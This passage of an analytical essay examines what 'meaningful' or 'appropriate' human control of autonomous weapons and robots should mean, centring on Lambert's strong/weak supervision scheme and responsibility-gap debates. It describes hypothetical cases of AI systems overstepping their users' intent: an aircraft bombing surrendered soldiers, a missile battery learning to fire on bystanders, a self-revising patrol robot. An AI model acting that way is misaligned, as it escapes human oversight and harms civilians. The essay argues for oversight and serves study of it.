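# What "appropriate" human supervision of AI and robots should mean, and the case for strong supervision as the minimum

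## The phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate supervision"

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep real rather than nominal control over what a weapon or another autonomous system does. The phrase comes from diplomacy over lethal autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can find and attack targets that no person has specifically chosen. Near-synonyms include "appropriate levels of human judgment", "significant supervision" and "human oversight". Governments, campaigners and churches have endorsed one or another of these phrases, but they disagree about what a machine's makers and users would have to do to meet the demand.

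Dominique Lambert, a philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, gave one strict answer in a 2017 study of autonomous weapons for a Catholic foundation near Geneva. The study also defines the basic terms.

### Robots, automation and autonomy

Lambert's *The Humanization of Robots* defines a robot as a system with three connected parts: sensors that collect information about the surroundings, processors that organise it using a program, and effectors that act on the surroundings. The system must also be able to work at least partly without a human, but it need not have a body. A program that trades shares counts as a software robot, or "bot", because it takes in prices, calculates, and places huge numbers of orders without a broker. A program that attacks computer networks also counts. A cruise missile does not, because Lambert requires that a physical robot's owner can in principle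 get it back after the mission. That exclusion looks dated now that armies use drones that hunt for a target and destroy themselves on it, but it matters little to Lambert's argument.

An automated system works without supervision, but its designer knows in advance exactly how it will respond to a given stimulus. An autonomous system is to some degree unpredictable. Lambert compares this to tossing a coin, where we know the two possible results and their odds but not which will come up. Similarly, a designer may know every behaviour open to a machine, and how likely each one is, without knowing which will occur at a particular place and time.

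The US Department of Defense defines autonomy differently. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, however simple or predictable the mechanism. A gun that fires at whatever crosses a beam of light is only automated under Lambert's definition but might well be autonomous under the department's, so two negotiators who both say "autonomous" may mean different machines.

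Another common set of terms describes the human's role. A human "in the loop" directs each action, as the pilot of a remotely flown drone does. A human "on the loop" watches the machine act and can correct or stop it. A human "out of the loop" does neither once the machine is running, though someone may still have written its program and set the area where it may operate. The meanings of these terms also vary. American policy counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as "in the loop" because a person picked the target, even though nobody steers the missile after launch. Lambert reserves the term for machines that a human pilots.

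### Where the phrases came from

The Pentagon did much to popularize the term "appropriate." In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. A person can exercise this judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding beforehand how, when, where and why to use it.

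*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that the phrase "meaningful human control" was first used by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation critical of autonomous weapons, in a 2013 report on British policy. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists the group's three requirements: the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target and its context, the operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible must answer for the outcome. By May 2014, when states held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the phrase was a major theme.

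The demand now extends well beyond weapons, usually under the name "human oversight". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses that term for high-risk civilian systems. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that human dignity depends on "a space for proper human control" over the choices of AI programs. The Holy See's envoy in Geneva repeated the passage to weapons negotiators two months later, in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024). The civilian term also has roots in European data-protection law, which had already given people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

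### An operator with seconds to decide

Trabucco offers a good test case. The software of an armed Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator receives an alert and a request to authorise a strike, and is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the operator has neither approved nor refused the strike, and the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

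By Article 36's criteria, no human had meaningful control, because nobody took a positive action to start the attack. By contrast, Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that humans are always in control of such weapons, because they design them, give them their missions, and decide when and where to use them. On that view, the people who sent out a drone able to fire without an answer had control but used it badly.

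Suppose instead that the operator takes a positive action by pressing "approve" in the fourteenth second. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot has meaningful human control even with only seconds to decide whether to fire a missile at an enemy too far away to see, and although everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and computers. The drone operator's position looks much the same. Yet *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, starts from the premise that merely pressing a "fire" button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. It is unclear whether fourteen seconds with a map and a probability amount to cognitive clarity. The answer may even depend on the display, since Trabucco suggests that an operator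 might respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 percent probability that it is not.

The two sides of this dispute can agree on every fact, including the timeline and the six deaths, and still disagree about what "meaningful" covers. Perhaps the pilot's few seconds count for more than the drone operator's because of the pilot's training and grasp of the whole engagement. That may well be the right distinction, but someone has to add it, because the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't include it.

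### Why diplomats kept the phrase vague, and who pays for it

Diplomats had reasons to leave the phrase loosely defined. Roff and Moyes write that the details stayed unsettled "so as to foster conversation and agreement", and that the word "meaningful" serves mainly as a sign that the concept needs further collective definition. The only premise besides the one about the button was that a machine applying force with no human control whatsoever is broadly unacceptable. Few delegates would reject either premise, so states could start from what they agreed on and negotiate the wide range of positions in between, which is valuable in a forum that works by consensus.

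The difficulty returned when people tried to define the terms. American policy uses "appropriate human judgment" where others use "meaningful human control", and Trabucco describes the result as a stalemate. Horowitz and Scharre warned of a similar problem in 2015. They wrote that without a definition, "meaningful human control" at best shifts the debate to what is meaningful, and risks becoming "an empty platitude" that appears to resolve issues it leaves unresolved.

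Engineers cannot build to the phrase "meaningful human control" because they have no test for whether control is meaningful, as they do for whether an abort command reaches a drone within half a second. Roff and Moyes concede that designers do not agree on what form of control they should be working to embed. Commanders face a related problem, often with less time to resolve it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define "appropriate human judgment" for the whole engagement process, so that commanders at different levels have guidance for activating these weapons in varying combat situations.

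After the six deaths, a court has to ask who failed to do what. If nobody specified in advance how much time, information or testing the operator needed, everyone involved can claim that their own part was appropriate. The court would also need to know what kind of rule it was applying. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two camps. One sees meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing laws of war. The other sees it as an additional requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal.

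### The Holy See's attempts at a standard

The Holy See, the central authority of the Catholic Church, takes part in the Geneva talks through a permanent observer mission. Lambert's strict definition came from its circle, and over twelve years its representatives have used a series of different adjectives to describe the human role. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the first meeting, on 13 May 2014, that "meaningful human intervention" must always be present in decisions over life and death (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). He argued that the moment of the lethal decision calls for compassion and insight, which nobody can program, and that even an "ethical governor", software meant to make a weapon obey the laws of war, would not be enough.

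Tomasi's emphasis had shifted by April 2015. In a second speech, also published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi called for a ban on lethal weapons that could escape "effective human control", and added that autonomy itself was not the main concern. Tomasi said one condition for using an armed robot is assurance that it will never do anything its user has forbidden in advance. An operator at a screen cannot provide that assurance, because it depends on what the robot's program makes possible.

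*The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021) reprints the mission's longer papers. The 2015 paper calls for "absolute human supervision" of every weapon system with lethal capacity. Taken literally, this standard is too strict. The paper concedes that no software, however sophisticated, can absolutely guarantee that a robot will avoid forbidden behaviour, so the standard would seem to rule out any armed robot that relies on software.

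The mission's paper of April 2016 is more usable. It sets three conditions for control over a partly autonomous robot to be "significant": a human can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the robot works in a bounded environment whose contents and likely events people know, and people know all of the robot's possible behaviours. Its example is an unarmed robot that enters a nuclear power plant to make repairs. The perimeter is well marked, but the robot can reprogram itself, so nobody can predict what it will do inside.

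Lambert's study, published the following year in the first edition of the same collection, turned the concern with a machine's possible behaviour into a requirement that humans control its programming and learning and be able to intervene while it runs. The mission later raised the issue of learning too, warning in August 2021 that swarms without direct supervision might pick wrong targets because of an unidentified bias that their "self-learning capabilities" had developed from limited data, according to National Catholic Reporter's *'Killer robots' pose threat to innocent civilians* (2021).

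That December the mission's chargé d'affaires, John Putzer, called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" and explained each word (Zengarini, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, Vatican News). Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and compliance with humanitarian law. Meaningful supervision implies that reference to the human person guides the research, development and use of weapons. Consistent supervision means that a weapon would never be able to contradict the main purpose the human authority prescribed for it. The first two explanations mostly restate the aim. The third gives an inspector something to look for, but because it concerns what a weapon is able to do, seeing the weapon behave well would not show that the requirement is met.

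Even the formula's sponsors did not settle on its wording. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* repeats the formula but replaces "supervision" with "oversight". In August 2024 Balestrero welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the negotiators' draft, but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of both. In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) again used "meaningful human control", and backed a proposal for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026.

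On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching, on artificial intelligence, which the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced ten days later. Leo writes that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). By then 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The Jesuit humanitarian worker Eberechukwu Owuamanam, writing on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, restated Leo's appeal using the older phrase, to say that no autonomous system should select and attack a human being without meaningful human control. Leo also asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design and develop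 these systems to those who rely on them for decisions, so his demand covers a weapon's makers as well as its operators.

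## Strong and weak supervision defined

Lambert listed the kinds of work involved in running a robot and asked which of them a human takes part in, whereas the Holy See's representatives tried different adjectives for human control. He had found many rival classifications of machines by degree of autonomy. He explained that people and machines can divide the work in many ways, so a person may do nearly everything in one respect and nothing in another. A single scale from "more control" to "less control" hides that difference.

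### Four processes

Lambert names four processes. Programming means writing or changing the instructions and objectives that determine what a machine can do. Piloting means directing its behaviour moment by moment, which either a human or the machine may do. A machine that pilots itself may still have supervision of piloting, in which a person watches from outside and can correct or stop it. Learning is any process by which data or experience changes how the machine behaves, and some machines do not learn.

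A machine can also program itself or learn without a person. Lambert's example of self-programming is the genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters an initial program and keeps the version that best suits a given task or environment. A self-learning machine finds correlations in the data it collects, forms new categories from them, and takes these categories into account when it acts later. A human tutor may choose the data and the surroundings, and may direct all or part of the learning. There may also be no human involvement.

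For each process, the human may keep full and permanent control, keep only "partial, indirect or intermittent" control, or leave the process entirely to the machine. Lambert links these degrees to the familiar labels "in", "on" and "out of" the loop in a table, where "yes" means a human takes part in the process and "no" means no human does, temporarily or permanently.

| Human's position | Programming | Piloting | Supervision of piloting | Learning |
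|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No | No | Yes or no |

In the top row a person steers the machine, which involves supervising it. In the other two rows the machine steers itself, and the rows differ only in whether somebody can step in. The labels "on the loop" and "out of the loop" therefore don't cover programming or learning. A diplomat who is promised that a human will stay on the loop still doesn't know whether anyone controls what the robot learns.

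The table leaves out three kinds of machine. Four yes-or-no answers give sixteen combinations, and four of these are impossible because nobody can steer a machine without supervising it. Lambert's rows cover nine of the remaining twelve. The missing three are machines that a human steers but whose programming or learning, or both, is outside human control. One example would be a drone with a pilot at the controls and target-recognition software that keeps adjusting itself. The pilot decides when to fire, but the software influences what the pilot takes to be a target. Such a drone may not belong with the machines that humans control most.

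### Strong supervision as a minimum

The distinction between strong and weak supervision comes from the on-the-loop row. That row leaves open whether people control the programming and whether they control the learning, which gives four cases. People may control both, only the programming, only the learning, or neither. In every case, somebody watches the robot and can interrupt it.

Supervision is strong only when people control both a machine's piloting and its learning or programming. Lambert calls a machine "partially supervised" if someone watches its piloting while its learning or programming escapes human control, and he later describes such cases as weak supervision. His proposal rests on the claim that significant supervision must be at least strong.

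Lambert appears to use "significant" for what diplomats call "meaningful". The preface to de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's collection presents the definitions as a way to clarify "appropriate" or "meaningful" supervision. The usual phrase in French, Lambert's own language, is "contrôle humain significatif", which he uses in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (Lambert, 2022), a paper for a French army research centre. His definition is therefore a proposal about what the diplomats' phrase should mean.

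The words "at least" make strong supervision necessary, but Lambert does not claim that it is sufficient. He warns in the same study that a supervisor may have too little time to prevent harm. The Reaper drone that fired while its operator was still deliberating was strongly supervised if the operator could have stopped it by refusing and if people controlled its programming and learning, yet it killed six noncombatants. Lambert's definition would lead an investigator to ask who wrote the rule that silence permits a strike, but meeting it would not show that the operator had enough time.

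The last column of the table, on human participation in learning, is best read as requiring that no learning take place outside human control. A machine that cannot learn meets this condition automatically. Read literally, the column would make supervision of such a machine weak, because no human takes part in its learning. Lambert cannot mean this, since he includes learning only "if such a process is possible", and his basic example of a supervised machine is one whose program a human has completely fixed. It is harder to say whether engineers can meet the condition by freezing a trained neural network.

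Lambert uses "supervision" to describe the relationship between people and a robot, whatever its training method. In machine learning, "supervised learning" means training a system on examples labelled with the right answers, and "weak supervision" means training it on imprecise labels. A robot trained on perfectly labelled examples is still under weak supervision in Lambert's sense if it later keeps learning with nobody in control. Similarly, when he warns of "unsupervised" learning, he means learning that no human oversees, whereas engineers use the word for training without labels, which they may oversee closely.

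### Two kinds of unpredictability

Lambert uses a coin toss to illustrate a tolerable kind of unpredictability, in which only the result of the particular toss is unknown. He calls this unpredictability of "local" behaviour, meaning behaviour in a particular situation. He accepts that people can indirectly supervise a machine that is unpredictable in this way by fixing all its possible behaviours in its program and knowing how probable each one is.

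A machine is "innovative" in Lambert's sense only when people do not know the full range of behaviours it might produce or the limits of its field of action, as with a coin that might grow a third side. Not knowing which behaviour will occur is not enough to make a machine innovative.

Suppose a sentry robot picks one of five patrol routes at random each night. The guards cannot predict which route it will take, but they can keep people away from all five. If the robot can invent routes, the guards can still follow it on a screen, but they can no longer prepare for everything it might do.

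A machine is harder to classify when people know its possible behaviours but not their probabilities, as with the results of tossing a bent coin. Lambert says that people have lost control of an innovative robot's possible behaviours in both the "deterministic" and the "statistical" sense, but he doesn't discuss this case. The omission is important for armed robots, because a commander may know that a gun will either fire or hold its fire and still have no idea how often it will fire at the wrong person.

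The same gun shows that a machine's range of behaviours depends on how finely one describes them. If the only options are "fire" and "hold fire", then every gun has a known range, even one that learns without any human control. Lambert's distinction between machines requires a more detailed description, such as which objects the gun fires at and under what circumstances. He hints at this when he writes that innovative machines may leave their expected geographical limits and contradict the objectives of those who deployed them. But he never states how much detail people must know to count as knowing the range.

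In his 2022 paper, Lambert warns that large numbers of interacting machines can produce collective behaviour that nobody foresaw, and that feedback between them can amplify it beyond control. It seems to follow that people could know the range of every robot in a swarm and still not know the range of the swarm. The 2017 definitions do not cover this case because they apply to one robot at a time. In the later paper, Lambert does not use the terms "strong" and "weak" but sets a broader requirement that constraints grounded in military and political intentions must limit what a system can do, and that its behaviour must never depend on its "pure inventiveness".

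Lambert uses "innovative" as a description, not as praise. He holds that a machine can produce new information and even new methods, but always by following rules, including rules for changing its own program. He reserves "creativity" for humans, who can step outside a framework or break one of their own rules because they understand what the rule is for. A reader can reject this view of the human mind and still accept the classification, which depends only on what people control and know.

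### Four types of robot

Lambert sums up his distinctions in four types of robot. Humans completely control the programming, piloting and learning of a "controlled" robot. A "supervised" robot is not piloted by a human, but a human can intervene in its piloting when this seems appropriate. An "autonomous" robot is one whose piloting humans cannot control, even by supervising it from outside, though they may still control the area in which it operates and know all its possible behaviours. An "innovative" robot is one whose programming and learning humans do not supervise.

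The supervised and autonomous types each have a strong and a weak form, which produces the following arrangement.

| Robot | Human part in piloting | Human control of programming and learning | Innovative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Pilots the robot | Both | No |
| Strongly supervised | Can intervene | Both | No |
| Weakly supervised | Can intervene | Missing for one or both | Yes |
| Weakly autonomous | None | Both | No |
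| Strongly autonomous | None | Missing for one or both | Yes |

The word "strong" is easy to misread because it describes human supervision in "strongly supervised" but the machine's independence in "strongly autonomous." Strongly supervised robots are the supervised robots that humans control most, while strongly autonomous robots are the autonomous robots that humans control least.

The innovative type also overlaps with two others, since every weakly supervised robot and every strongly autonomous robot is innovative. Lambert's scheme is more accurately described as three types, distinguished by the human's part in piloting, plus a separate property that depends on programming and learning.

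Weakly autonomous robots show why the classification needs both parts. Such a robot is not innovative, because people control its programming and learning and know what it can do. But it fails Lambert's test for significant supervision, because nobody can intervene while it operates. He sees a place for machines that act without a human in civilian life, and suggests that an aircraft might take over the controls to avoid a crash if it detects dangerous behaviour by a pilot who has had a severe physical or mental breakdown. He calls the absence of supervision "extremely problematic" for lethal systems, but the ban he proposes at the end of the study concerns innovative armed robots. A weapon could therefore fall below his minimum for supervision and still not be covered by the ban.

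### A drone, a gun and a robot that keeps learning

Lambert places most of the aerial drones in use in 2017 in the top row of his table. The Belgian Red Cross (Croix-Rouge de Belgique, 2021) similarly says that an operator of the armed drones then in use selects the target from a distance and decides to strike it at a particular time and place. A remotely flown drone is a controlled robot as long as people also control its programming and any learning in its software. It exceeds Lambert's minimum because its human pilot does more than supervise.

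Suppose a ship has a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles. Its designers have fixed its program, it does not learn, and a sailor can stop it at any time. The gun directs its own fire, so it is not a controlled robot. It is strongly supervised because the sailor can intervene and people determined everything the program can do. If the sailor leaves the post and nobody else can stop the gun, it becomes weakly autonomous, even though its program has not changed.

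Many lawyers and diplomats would leave this gun out of the debate over autonomous weapons. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) distinguishes autonomous weapons from remote-controlled and automatic systems, much as Lambert distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. But his questions about supervision also apply to an automatic gun, which is useful because people have long used automated lethal weapons, according to a report of the French Assemblée nationale.

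As a last example, consider a robot that patrols a military depot and challenges anyone who behaves suspiciously. A guard watches it on a screen and can halt it with a button. Every night it revises its criteria for suspicious behaviour using the day's recordings, which nobody selects, and nobody checks the revision. On Monday it challenges people who climb the fence, and by Friday it may be challenging people who walk with a limp. The stop button works equally well on both days. Lambert would call this robot weakly supervised and therefore innovative, even though a human is on the loop throughout.

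The guard at the depot and the sailor at the gun have the same job and the same power to intervene, but Lambert puts their machines in opposite categories because of what other people did, or failed to do, before the shift began.

### Ambiguities in the wording

The most important ambiguity is in the word "or". Lambert calls supervision weak if the human "does not have control over its programming or its learning". In everyday English, a person who "does not have a car or a bicycle" has neither. Read this way, the definition counts supervision as weak only when humans control neither the programming nor the learning. People wrote and still control the depot robot's original program, so its supervision would be neither strong nor weak.

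The other reading is that supervision is weak as soon as humans lack control over either programming or learning. Lambert's text supports this reading better. He introduces the term "weak supervision" right after describing machines that escape human control in their learning or in their programming, and he applies it to "these cases". He also argues that every weakly supervised machine is innovative, since humans have lost control "at the level of programming or learning", and he earlier described innovative machines as self-learning or self-programmable. He also writes "and/or" in his conclusion.

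Weak supervision seems not to require the loss of control over both a machine's programming and its learning, because the partly supervised machines Lambert describes would then have no place in his final scheme. Two passages suggest otherwise. In one sentence he calls machines innovative when humans lose control of their programming *and* learning, and he also glosses weak supervision as "no indirect human intervention", which sounds like a complete absence of control. But the English text is a translation, by Antoine Abi Ghanem of the Holy See's mission, so the word "and" alone is not strong evidence.

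The choice affects which weapons a ban would cover. In their preface to the collection, Abi Ghanem and Saldi describe innovative armed robots as having no human supervision of their programming, piloting *and* learning, with the human entirely out of the loop. A ban based on that description would not cover an armed version of the depot robot, because a guard is watching it. Lambert is not entirely consistent. At one point he proposes considering a ban on armed robots that nobody pilots or supervises and whose programming or learning people have given up controlling, which would not cover the armed depot robot either. But he ends by asking for a ban "in all cases" on innovative armed robots as he has precisely defined them, which includes weakly supervised ones. The broader ban fits his definitions better.

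Lambert also describes the required control over programming and learning in three ways that do not obviously agree. He says that a human must "permanently" supervise both processes, that the human must retain "full control" over them, and that the human's intervention is "indirect". For the depot robot's nightly revisions, permanent supervision suggests that an engineer follows the learning whenever it takes place. Full control suggests that no revision takes effect until someone has approved it. Indirect intervention might require only that someone choose the recordings and set limits on what may change, without being present while the robot learns.

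The tension is sharper because Lambert, when he introduces the degrees of control, uses "full and permanent" for a human in the loop and "indirect" for a human on the loop. Yet in defining a strongly supervised robot, he mentions full control and then adds "indirect human intervention" in brackets, as though one explained the other.

His examples of indirect supervision suggest a way to reconcile the phrases. They include limiting where a machine may operate, determining its authorised behaviours, making it stop automatically, and writing a program that limits all its possible actions without selecting any particular one. On this reading, "indirect" means that people set limits in advance instead of directing each action, "full" means that the limits cover everything the machine can come to do, and "permanent" means that they never lapse. An engineer could then leave the depot robot to learn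 overnight, provided that nothing it learned could take its behaviour outside a range that people had fixed and understood. This requires less than constant watching, but considerably more than only choosing the recordings.

Control over programming also requires more than writing the rule by which a machine changes. In Lambert's example, somebody wrote the genetic algorithm and chose the test by which it selects a new program, so a human had some influence over every program it produces. Lambert still treats this kind of self-programming as a route to innovative machines.

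One difficulty remains in Lambert's definition of "innovative", which combines a cause (humans do not supervise the programming or the learning) with an effect (they no longer know all the robot's possible behaviours). He treats the two as inseparable, writing that losing control implies "an immediate loss of knowledge" of what the robot can do. But suppose the depot robot is unarmed, and a mechanical limiter that its software cannot alter keeps it inside the fence and below walking pace. Nobody supervises its learning, yet people know a good deal about the range of its behaviour. Lambert himself counts geographical limits as a form of indirect supervision.

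His wording gives priority to the cause, since he defines an innovative robot by the missing supervision and then describes what happens "in this case". An inspector following this definition would examine how people control the robot's programming and learning, and would classify the depot robot as innovative despite its limiter. An inspector who cared only about the effect would check what the robot can still do with the limiter in place, and might approve the robot.

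## The argument for controlling programming and learning

The guard at the depot already has a stop button, so Lambert must explain why somebody should also control what the robot learns at night. He gives his reasons in several places in the 2017 study but never as a single argument, so they are put together here.

1. Whoever uses a system that can kill must be able to answer for what it does.
2. To answer for it, they must know the range of things it may do.
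3. They lose that knowledge when the system's programming or learning escapes human control.
4. Watching the system from outside does not restore the knowledge.

Therefore, significant supervision is at least strong supervision.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that supervision is significant only if it leaves people able to answer for the machine. Lambert seems to accept this. He equates "meaningful" control with "effective" control, and writes that people must maintain control over programming and learning to "keep an effective accountability".

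The words "at least" mean that the argument only has to show that strong supervision is necessary, but the premises support only part of that conclusion. People can know the full range of a gun even if nobody can stop it once it is running, so the power to intervene needs a separate defence.

### Why somebody must be able to answer

Lambert argues that only a human being can answer for a death. He follows Kant in holding that nobody can impute an act to a thing, and a robot is a thing. He therefore objects to the European Parliament's suggestion to give the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which he thinks would hide the people responsible for them.

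Lambert also argues that delegating an act can remove what is human in it, because people reveal themselves in what they consciously decide to do. When a general sends out an innovative robot, what the robot does may no longer be connected to anything the general decided, even though the general seems to have carried out a military operation. Lambert sees a similar process in finance, where he thinks high-speed automated trading has deprived the real economy of its substance.

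His 2022 paper turns this idea into a rule for defence against swarms and other attacks too fast for people to handle. Lambert accepts that an army may use robots purely for defence and delegate some powers to them. But the robots must strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities who deployed them, a principle he calls "permanent preservation of the meaning of actions". An act performed through a machine makes human sense only while it serves the purpose its users gave it. Keeping to that purpose also keeps responsibility traceable, which matters because people must be able to answer for their acts at all times.

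"Permanent" supervision is important for systems that learn. Lambert warns in the same paper that if a system quickly relearns to match an enemy's reactions and nobody supervises the change, it may no longer serve its users' purposes. For example, a missile battery that protects a town might learn that it takes less incoming fire when it shoots at everyone who approaches a suspected launch site. It would still protect the town, perhaps better than before, but no person would have decided that it should shoot those people.

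A reader can accept premise 1 without any of this philosophy. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also reaches this conclusion, using just war theory. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that without responsible people there would be nobody to prosecute for war crimes.

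### The responsibility gap

Few people reject premise 1, but some philosophers doubt that anybody can satisfy it once machines learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines, where the user can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do in normal use. This gives the user enough control to be responsible for the results. For example, if you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles are not supposed to explode.

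A machine that learns during use has no such fixed list. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was sold. Nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He does not argue for giving up these machines, because he thinks society can no longer do without them.

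Sparrow does conclude from the gap that using weapons that choose their own targets is unethical. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could not foresee what it would learn. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

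Lambert's position is less radical than it first appears, because he agrees that a person who commits a crime through an intermediary, human or mechanical, remains fully responsible in principle. But he worries that in practice an armed robot works as a "technological screen" between the decision and the death, so the people in charge can blame a malfunction, call for one expert report after another, and drag out the trial until nobody is convicted. He thinks some states might choose innovative weapons for this reason.

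The best-developed reply to Matthias and Sparrow is Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), which accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and defines control strictly. You control an outcome if you can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if you gave it, and in none of them if you did not. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in similar situations it would have bombed another column or nothing at all. But the commander does control whether the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none, and therefore whether people face the risk.

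Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies but is obviously responsible. Responsibility does not require bad intentions either. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue and both the climber and a ranger die, the head has to answer for taking the risk, despite having wanted both to survive.

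Other replies also focus on the people who deploy the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) holds that the commander keeps the control needed for blame simply by having been able to choose whether to activate the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the problem can be solved if we consider the military chain of command as a whole.

If these replies are right, they seem to undermine Lambert's argument. A commander who can answer for any weapon just by having chosen to use it could answer for an armed version of the depot robot, whatever it had learned overnight. But Himmelreich uses "answerable" to mean that others may demand an explanation, and perhaps an apology, from the commander. A commander can owe an explanation without having a good one. Himmelreich assumes that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction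 is, so his commander can say what risk they took and why it was worth taking. A commander who sends out an innovative weapon can't give that explanation, and can say only that the weapon might have done anything.

That commander is not excused. Himmelreich thinks people are blameworthy when they take risks recklessly, and Lambert calls it "irresponsible" to let a weapon evolve when it might learn unacceptable behaviour. So premise 1 still holds if "able to answer" means able to justify using the weapon, rather than merely open to blame afterwards. Lambert then needs to show only that the responsible person has no defence, which is a more modest claim than that nobody is responsible.

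A commander could be morally responsible for the harm a weapon causes and still be acquitted in a criminal court. Knowing the weapon's documented capabilities may not be enough to show that the commander should have known what it would do, and is therefore liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that the leading authority points against liability, partly because a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

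### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Premise 2 does not require anyone to predict each act. Sparrow points out that commanders who use long-range artillery accept that some shells will miss, and remain responsible for those that do. They can reasonably accept this because they know roughly how far shells scatter, and so can refuse to fire near a school. If a shell might turn in flight and hit a different town, no officer could say whether firing it was reasonable.

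But commanders also send out soldiers without knowing everything they might do. Soldiers improvise and disobey, and some commit massacres. If people could be responsible only for things whose full range of behavior they knew, nobody could be responsible for an army. Yet Himmelreich notes that US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do.

Lambert considers a version of this objection, in which a defender of innovative robots says that the robots only imitate human creativity. He replies that, in his view, only humans understand what a rule is for. That understanding might matter in one of his examples, where a surrendering fighter still holds a gun harmlessly in one hand. A soldier who knows why we spare people who surrender can spare this fighter, even if the rulebook says that anyone holding a gun is a combatant.

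This answer is only partly convincing. Understanding a rule does not make a soldier predictable, and many war criminals understood the rules they broke. The claim about machines is also harder to defend than it was in 2017, because a language model can now explain why soldiers must spare an enemy who surrenders. Lambert would call this imitation, and he says that even a machine that passed every test of human intelligence would only have shown that it imitates a human being. But then no behaviour could count as evidence against his view of the mind, and a reader who does not already share that view has little reason to adopt it.

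His own first premise supports a better answer. A soldier who shoots prisoners can stand trial for it. The officer may also be at fault, but even if the soldier was unpredictable, someone can still be held responsible for the killing. A robot cannot take on any of the responsibility, so its users need to know more about it than an officer needs to know about a soldier. Premise 2 should therefore apply only to things that cannot be held responsible for what they do.

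Child soldiers are a hard case for this version, because they are people and yet cannot fully answer for what they do. Sparrow uses them to argue that the responsibility gap is real, because they are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, disagree and hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, responsible for the killings by children whom his group abducted and armed. In their view, it is negligent to give anyone a tool without making sure they are competent to use it, as it would be to let a learner drive a car alone. Sparrow and his critics disagree about whom to blame, but both think it wrong to arm someone who can neither be relied on nor held to account.

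### What testing can establish

Lambert gives two reasons for premise 3. A self-programming weapon may redefine its own objectives, and a weapon that learns without guidance may come to treat as normal whatever happens often around it. He mentions learning programs that were exposed to constant racist and warlike talk and soon began to produce it.

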